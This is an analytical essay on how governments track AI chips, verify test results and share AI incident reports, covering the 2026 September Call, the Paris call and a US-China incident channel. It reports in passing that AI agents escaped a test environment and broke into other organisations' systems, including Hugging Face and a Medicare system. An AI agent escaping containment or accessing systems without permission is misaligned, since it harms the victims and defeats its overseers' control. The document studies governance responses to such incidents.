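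A *chain-of-custody record* tracks each chip from owner to owner. The manufacturer enters the chip's identity in a register, and the seller and the buyer both confirm every sale. If only the seller confirmed, it could claim to have sold chips to a firm that never received them. Tracking is easy at the start, because nearly all AI chips come from TSMC, but it gets harder once the chips leave the factory. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

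Companies used to track chips by having employees watch the production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is too expensive for millions of chips, and employees can take bribes as easily as customs clerks can. Getting the evidence from the chips themselves is cheaper.

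### Asking a chip where it is

A *ping-based location check* measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

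The check must also confirm that the right chip is answering. Each chip signs its answers with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that if someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place, so they think location checks between rival states would probably need more tamper-resistant chips. A government might have the skill to extract a key even if a smuggling ring does not.

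CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating chips, which were inspections in person, by mail or by video, inventory software, and methods based on satellites or network signals. Only in-person inspections and ping checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling rates. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, since nobody has yet compared the two methods in large-scale use. The researchers also told Tavenner that ping checks have serious limitations, and they would keep inspections for following up suspicious cases.

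Until recently, chip companies publicly doubted that tracking chips would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements.

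On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. For comparison, one estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* explains that each chip uses a certificate built in at the factory to sign a report on its temperature, power use and network delays. American officials can compare the result with the site named on the export licence. Smugglers are unlikely to install the software, but if a chip sold to a participating company never reports, Nvidia has a reason to ask where it went.

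The bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Chip makers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted, and would allow several methods, including periodic on-site audits and ping checks. Rehman, a blogger, objects that inspections must be random or at short notice, because otherwise a company can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

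A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or a customer with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres in South-East Asia whose chips are in their licensed locations.

These checks give the United States information about other countries' chips, and those countries have to trust the American results. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. A coalition might reduce this distrust if several members ran the servers that time the signals and each could check the answers, but they would still depend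 on Nvidia's software.

### Inspectors and intelligence

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart write that states could do this immediately, whereas most of the other methods they examined need years of research. The obstacle, as in Coe and Vaynman's theory, is that inspectors may see too much.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 2% are missing, an inspector who asks to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 10%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching diverted shipments than the theft of a few chips, and whole shipments matter more to a country that wants to train a large model.

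National intelligence can reveal chips that don't appear on any list. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. Now that smugglers know about the trackers, they can search shipments for them.

Some newer evidence comes from public sources, so it avoids the disclosure dilemma. In October 2026 a security firm, Lava, found 32 restricted Nvidia chips by scanning the internet for exposed monitoring pages. The pages had Chinese IP addresses, but Lava cautioned that the chips might be elsewhere and that it had not established any violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

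Another method examines published AI models. Training starts from random-looking numbers, which computers generate differently depending on the type of chip. Will Depue, an American researcher, found that some of these numbers survive training. Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of them from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek using a recent Nvidia chip, but could not do so using an older one. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had already said what chips they used, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. The method shows what kind of chip a developer used, but the developer could have rented that chip legally abroad.

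Any government can repeat such tests, so it doesn't have to trust another government's results. But the targets can read about the tests too. Operators can then close their monitoring pages, and developers can generate their starting numbers differently or stop publishing their models.

### Checking test results and incident reports

A government can check a claim about what a model can do by repeating the test, if it has access to the same model. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. They could put the model and the questions into a secure enclave that releases only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that recent chips already make some checks of this kind possible, though probably not securely enough to hold up against every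 state. The tester also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one the developer actually uses.

An incident report is harder to verify than a shipment or a test result. Checks on chips work partly because the factory's records show how many were made, so a missing chip can be noticed. Scher and Thiergart apply the same reasoning to the use of chips. A data centre would account for its chips' working hours, and any unexplained hours would have to be too few for a forbidden training run. But nobody knows the total number of AI incidents, and a near miss has no victim who might hold a matching record.

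A government usually can't tell what share of incidents a partner reports, so it can mistake a lack of reports for a lack of incidents. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner had a serious incident this year. If the partner reports 80% of its incidents, a year without a report lowers that chance to 17%. If the partner reports only 20%, the chance falls only to 44%.

A government can roughly estimate how many incidents have occurred in a partner's country by comparing the partner's reports with its own list. Suppose the partner reports 12 incidents, and the government independently learns of 10, of which 4 are also on the partner's list. The partner has reported 40% of the incidents the government found. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 30, and about 12 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are easiest to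 hide from one government are likely to be easy to hide from the other.

Companies' own logs could provide better evidence. To keep a company from deleting an entry unnoticed, each new entry can include a short digital fingerprint of everything before it. A partner government can store the latest fingerprint without being able to read the log. If anyone later changes the log, it will no longer match the stored fingerprint. But this protects only what the company recorded, and someone still has to recognise the incident in the log. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after reviewing billions of past runs. If one run in a billion contained an incident, an auditor who read a million at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. An agreed program could instead search all the logs inside an enclave and release only the number of suspected incidents, but it would miss any kind of incident that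 its designers hadn't thought of.

Company employees may know about incidents that a search would miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim, and these methods need no new technology. A government that wanted to convince partners it had had no incidents could let them choose which engineers to interview, and promise not to punish anyone for what they said. But an engineer who can describe a near miss can usually also describe the model's capabilities, so a government with a lead to protect would have reason to refuse interviews even if it had no incident to hide.

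## AI incident and evaluation sharing among willing governments

Friendlier governments have mostly begun with meetings rather than the inspections and sealed enclaves that states need when they distrust each other. In November 2024, officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network of the government bodies that test AI models. Almost two years later, after a series of AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a larger group of governments began to discuss reporting incidents to each other.

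### The network of institutes

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans for research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and help for countries with less expertise. Members intended to share their most relevant research, and possibly results from their domestic tests, "as appropriate". Each institute decides for itself what is appropriate, so it can keep this promise without sharing anything sensitive.

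Members have run at least three joint tests. In February 2025 Singapore and Japan announced a report on the safety of language models in various languages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). The third test examined AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. It covered fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of confidential data. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

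UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the network's ten members as participants. The exception is the United States, which is still a member and is home to most of the leading developers.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its membership stayed the same, but its remit narrowed. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) described the change as part of a wider trend of dropping "safety" from names. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, called it a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

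Institutes can't make much use of each other's results without working on methods, though this work may look like a way to avoid sharing anything important. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. A government that received both figures might think they described two very different models.

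The network finished its first guide to good practice around the time it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide covers evaluation settings, scoring, and how to bring out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Anyone can read it, so outsiders benefit as much as members, but this is harmless because good methods lose little value when others copy them.

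The network's public output therefore consists mainly of methods, joint tests and lessons from running them. It doesn't show any institute sharing its results on an unreleased model, or an incident report, with the others. Members may have shared both in private, and may have agreed rules for doing so. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published 15 months after the launch, still listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question.

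In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by ISED, the Canadian industry department, Canada's institute suggested that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method, state which version of the model they tested, and admit what they are unsure of. It also suggested that they withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test, such as a set of questions about biological weapons or a working method for getting past safeguards. This is sensible advice for a published report. Thurnherr tried to use tiers to answer the separate question of what one institute should tell another in confidence.

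### The September Call

The network's founders had planned to exchange research and test results, and gave little attention to incidents. Incidents became hard to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and, to complete a task, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software. About 700 agents were involved, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said that their AI had also hacked other organisations. News of the Medicare breach followed in September. Governments and the public learned much of what they knew about these events from the companies whose models were involved.

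Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders. Stubb published it on 21 September. The leaders call on companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also call on governments to coordinate their standards and become more transparent, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

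News reports gave different counts of the countries that signed the statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission, while InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counted 22. The statement's page initially listed 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Those names therefore represented 20 countries and the Commission.

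By 28 October another 11 countries had endorsed it, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. That brought the total to 31 countries and the Commission.

The United States and China did not sign the statement, and Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch. The day after the statement appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

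Only four of the first 20 countries to join the Call had their own seats in the network of institutes: Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Britain and the United States, whose institutes have the best access to leading developers, belonged to the network but did not join the Call at its launch. Most of the governments that asked for shared incident reports would therefore hear about an incident late. Australia was a partial exception because it could describe the Medicare breach from the victim's side.

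InfoCom reported that Stubb told Politico the aim was to build momentum and eventually bring in the United States and China. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development, which made the Call easier to sign. Its quick growth to 31 countries suggests that this helped.

This momentum may still not persuade the holdouts to join, because the Call so far gives members nothing that outsiders lack and does not penalise those who stay out. The US government can read any standard the signatories publish without signing the Call itself. It would have more reason to join if the signatories were exchanging reports it wanted to see.

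### Singapore's proposal to start small

The leaders who signed had different ideas about what to build. Stubb personally favoured a new body within the United Nations, modelled on the IAEA, but left its form open to avoid deterring governments wary of the UN. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. An institution like the IAEA could examine secret evidence on its members' behalf, but governments would have to negotiate its powers, staff it and persuade intelligence agencies to trust it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, preferred to leave such questions for later.

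On 28 October Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. At least nine of the 31 countries that had endorsed the Call were absent from this first big follow-up. At the meeting, Wong proposed that interested countries run a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents.

In Wong's plan, participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share about each, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Once they had found the practical difficulties and gained some confidence, they could consider a wider framework. Small groups of countries from different regions would lead work on particular tools, and each country would contribute according to its interests and abilities.

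How countries categorize AI incidents can determine whether they report them. Suppose an AI agent gains access to a hospital's database but copies nothing. One country might record a serious incident, another a near miss, and a third an ordinary software fault that nobody passes on. If the three compared their totals, the country with the broadest definition would look the most dangerous, which would give it a reason to narrow that definition.

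Wong also pointed out that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other users encounter serious failures and near misses too. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these incidents. If a coalition accepts users' reports, a country with no leading AI company can contribute, and a small group of countries can start sharing without the US government's help.

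A hospital can report that a model deleted its appointment records, but perhaps only the developer's logs would show why. Several hospitals in different countries could still establish that the same thing had happened to all of them, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss five matching complaints than one.

Including near misses would also give a small pilot enough reports to learn from. If five countries each averaged one serious incident every two years, a one-year pilot would receive two or three reports on average, with about an 8% chance of receiving none. If near misses are ten times as common, they would add about 25 reports. That should be enough to find out whether the forms make sense and whether anybody acts on the reports. Minor reports would also do little damage if they leaked.

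The pilot's main weakness is that participation would be entirely voluntary, so a country could free ride. Members could discourage this by asking each country for a monthly report, even if its officials had looked and found nothing. A country could still file a false report, but the official who had to sign it would at least have been asked to look.

Wong's proposal, as reported, did not name the participants or set a starting date. Wong cited aviation as a model, but aviation's system took decades to reach its present form.

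### The Paris call

On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Declaration, and this time companies signed as well as governments.

Not every guest at the meeting signed, although Macron wrote in a post afterwards that it had secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists as signatories four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft,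 Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. The same was true of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some press reports named Japan as a signatory, but it is not on the Canadian list.

All six governments had already endorsed the September Call, so Paris brought in companies but no new governments. Macron invited far fewer than 31 leaders, so it would be unfair to treat the drop from 31 countries to six as a fall in support. Nine governments, including France, were represented by their leaders, and six of them signed.

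Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks, but stressed that states might supervise models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Both countries may therefore share information with the signatories anyway, so the list of signatures may understate how much countries cooperate.

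#### Early warnings

The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments also plan to open secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. These could be particularly useful for reporting near misses, which only a few engineers may know about.

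Companies usually learn of an incident first, so it makes sense to have them sign. A company can warn the governments at risk directly, without waiting for its home government to pass the warning on. But of the four companies that admitted in the summer that their AI had hacked others, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

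American companies may also be unwilling or unable to bypass the US government on the most sensitive matters, such as their encryption findings. The Paris call came from a group that doesn't include the US government, so it is probably most useful for incidents that have little to do with national security, or that have already harmed someone in another country.

The signatories to a warning system also need to agree on how soon after discovery a company must warn a victim, and how hard it must look. Otherwise, a company could repeat OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach and still say it had kept its promise.

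#### The public repository

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. They want a common risk assessment framework that draws on the work of the network of institutes. If the format drew on the network's guide, readers could compare models without first working out how many attempts each tester allowed.

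Such a repository would give outsiders everything members get, and by definition it would contain nothing that could hurt the supplier. It could still put some pressure on companies, because if nine developers publish a result for cyber attacks and a tenth leaves that entry blank, readers will wonder why.

The exemption for sensitive results complicates this. Suppose evaluators test how well ten models can help someone make a biological weapon, publish reassuring results for eight, and withhold alarming results for the other two. Anyone looking for a dangerous model would then know which two to try. Evaluators could prevent this by withholding the biological weapons results for every model, but the repository would then have nothing on one of the subjects that governments worry about most.

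A possible compromise is to publish results on ordinary risks and share dangerous results through a closed channel, with the same rule for every model. The Paris signatories have agreed only to the public part. They would need to decide who could read the dangerous results, which might be easier for six governments than for 31.

### Promises without penalties

Neither the September Call nor the Paris call binds anyone. The September Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and does not require testing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris meeting.

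Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that there was nothing wrong with the content of the Paris statement. But without regulators to follow up, Martin-Bariteau argued, it would never work, because voluntary standards for the AI industry had not worked before. The interview appeared in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

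AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the September Call for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while companies carried on as before. He said the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking. He added that the recklessness would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

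Heavy fines could make companies more careful, but they could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine for a break-in by its AI agent, and there is a 20% chance that the authorities will find out if the company doesn't report it. Hiding the break-in costs the company $20 million on average, while reporting it costs the full $100 million. An additional fine of more than $400 million for concealment would make reporting cheaper. Governments that want both punishment and information would therefore have to punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

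These critics mostly want to change how companies behave. Legal force may matter less for an exchange between governments. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have told each other about refused export licences for almost 30 years, although they are not legally bound to do so.

Wassenaar's notices have fixed contents and a deadline, so an auditor could count the late ones. The promises of autumn 2026 cannot be checked this way, because a government that promised to "strengthen" its warnings can always claim it has. Common categories and a deadline would probably help these initiatives more than putting the same vague promises into a treaty.

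Wong's pilot would supply some of that detail, which is a good reason to begin with it. The participants could write a short form, try it on real cases and fix what doesn't work before 31 governments have to agree on the wording. Starting small also makes it easier to see who is contributing, since everyone in a group of five will notice if one member hasn't sent a report all year.

By early December 2026, the public record of the Call, the pilot and the Paris meeting consisted of signatures, speeches and plans. It contained no case of one government giving another a sensitive report under any of them. That is unsurprising after less than three months, and confidential reports wouldn't appear in public anyway. Still, the participants could publish a few figures without revealing secrets. The most useful would be how many reports each member had received with information it couldn't have found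 in the press, how long after the event they arrived, and how many led to a fix.

### WAICO and the case for breadth

WAICO, the cooperation organisation that China founded, seeks a large membership first. It has 29 founding signatories, almost as many as the 31 countries behind the September Call, and both remain open to others. WAICO's members have joined a formal organisation, while the countries behind the Call have only endorsed a statement. WAICO also includes China, one of the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. But it had no budget mechanism, so it was not yet well placed to run a reporting system.

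The number of countries a reporting system needs depends partly on the rarity of the failures it is meant to catch. Suppose all the countries use the same AI model, and each has the same independent chance of noticing a particular failure in a given year. The table shows the chance that at least one country notices it.

| Chance that one country notices the failure | One country | Five countries | 30 countries |
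|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A group of five already gets much of the benefit for fairly common failures, which supports Singapore's approach, but it will usually find no rare ones, so a broad membership is far more useful for those. In practice, countries' chances of finding a failure aren't independent, because those with similar software and habits tend to notice the same things. A group from different regions should therefore do better than five neighbours.

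Sharing among many countries is particularly useful for downloadable models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can search its logs for problems, but one that publishes a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do, can't see what the model does on other people's machines. Reports from users in dozens of countries could help such a developer find faults it would otherwise miss.

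But members would have to be willing to share such information. A government that relies on cheap Chinese AI may hesitate to embarrass a Chinese company in an organisation that China founded, just as an American ally may prefer to complain to Washington in private. Governments would learn most by hearing about both Chinese and American models, but the draft American letter against joining both sides' coalitions may discourage some from trying.

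## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Neither the United States nor China signed the September Call or the Paris call, but in the same autumn they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Their companies build most of the strongest models, so each government could tell the other a lot. But as rivals, they risk more by sharing than the friendlier governments behind the two calls.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

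American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not formalise it at the time.

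On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI", and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

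It accepted within a week, at Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. The White House published the result late on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
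| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that the two sides probably drafted them together. The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it *super intelligence* (SI), the term Trump prefers to AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but it kept its own. Neither text repeats Bessent's condition that an incident should affect national security, so both could cover much more than the original proposal.

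In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. A week after the speech, the channel was still not operating. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, as VOA (2026) relayed.

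Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A 2024 understanding between the two countries covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA found no mention of the new agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so outsiders have only Bessent's description of it.

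By early December, neither government had announced that the incident channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. Trump and Xi were about to hold their fourth meeting of 2026, which gave them another chance to settle the details.

### What the channel would carry

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent described a direct channel for either government to tell the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese system, for example, Washington would warn Beijing. Neither government has publicly defined a serious incident.

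Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different definitions of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese server without permission but changed nothing would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents.

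A very low reporting threshold would swamp the channel. A British organisation, CLTR, counted 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Most were presumably minor, and many would not have concerned both countries. But a high threshold leaves room for argument, and Huxiu expects the hardest dispute to be over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. The sender could use that power to withhold anything embarrassing, and the receiver could use it to demand an explanation for whatever it is curious about. The governments could avoid some of these arguments by listing a few events that always require a notice, such as an AI agent entering a power grid.

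The two countries also have to decide which officials will respond when the other side reports an incident. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry says that the dialogue is part of the trade consultations led by He and Bessent, and that the two held its first session in September. These officials know each other and meet often, but a tariff dispute could interrupt their contact just when an AI accident happens. In September the two countries extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. Triolo suggests using dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. They could handle most incidents themselves. Sisson proposes that anything affecting nuclear command systems go quickly to the leaders.

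Bessent's promise of a prompt warning has no deadline. A government also can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't reported. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with a reporting deadline like California's 15 days, a warning that Washington sent within an hour of finding out could reach Beijing two weeks late. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that companies have no role in the proposed channel.

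The governments also have not said what the receiver may do with a warning. It would want to repair its own systems, but it might also publish the warning, impose sanctions on the company responsible, or study the incident to learn how the model got in. An agreement could forbid some of these uses, but as with any conditional disclosure, the receiver would keep the knowledge even if it broke its promise.

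### Why a rival might send a warning

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks may take it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an incident like the OpenAI break-ins was not deliberate.

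Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in their power grid and think there is a 30% chance it is an attack. They expect the United States to call and explain 80% of real accidents, but also to pass off 40% of attacks as accidents. If Washington calls, their estimate falls to 18%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 56%. Without a channel, they could have inferred little from silence, so opening one makes it riskier for Washington to say nothing.

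A warning is much more convincing if it arrives before the other side has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. If Washington would send such an early warning after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving one should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was an attack from 30% to 4%. This is a good reason to report a few facts quickly and investigate later.

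A near miss in 2026 shows how an AI error could lead to a military clash, though it wasn't an AI incident of the kind Bessent described. On 18 September, CNN reported, citing four sources, that American analysts had used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to Huxiu's retelling, aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

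Huxiu suggests that this episode led to the channel, because Bessent met He two days after the report came out. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and they had already agreed in May to talk about AI. A hotline would have done little to correct the chatbot's mistake, since China would have denied carrying nuclear parts whether or not it was true. It would have been more useful after a boarding, when American officials had to explain the incident before the Chinese navy responded.

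Rivals can also gain by warning each other about third parties. Bessent has said that the talks could cover uncontrollable agents, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that spread to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If American officials learn that a criminal gang is using AI to attack banks in both countries, they can tell China without admitting any fault, though they may still have to hide how they know. Either country could still be blamed if the gang uses one of its models, as Bessent implied in November when he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks.

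Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the US and China don't need to trust each other first, as long as both accept that they share some vulnerabilities. This seems right for sending a notice without an explanation. But the receiver still needs some reason to believe the notice, and a state has less reason to explain an incident if it expects the other to disbelieve every explanation.

### Reasons to stay silent

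A warning about an AI incident can reveal both strengths and weaknesses. If the United States reports that an experimental agent broke into a well-defended Chinese network, China learns that an American laboratory has a model that can do this, that the laboratory lost control of it, and that China's defences failed. American officials might prefer to keep all three secret.

Their choice will depend on how likely China is to find out. Suppose a warning does the sender 5 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, and being caught after staying silent does 10. The sender should give warning only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%. A channel between rivals will therefore mostly carry news of incidents that the other side would probably have noticed anyway. Quiet break-ins, such as the one at Medicare that the Australian authorities missed, are unlikely to be reported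 through it, and near misses are even less likely.

The closeness of the race makes information about capabilities more sensitive. In some of the race models, rivals who learn they are nearly level take less care over safety. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Huxiu cites a ranking based on users' votes in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means users would prefer it about 55% of the time. These votes are a poor measure of hacking ability, though.

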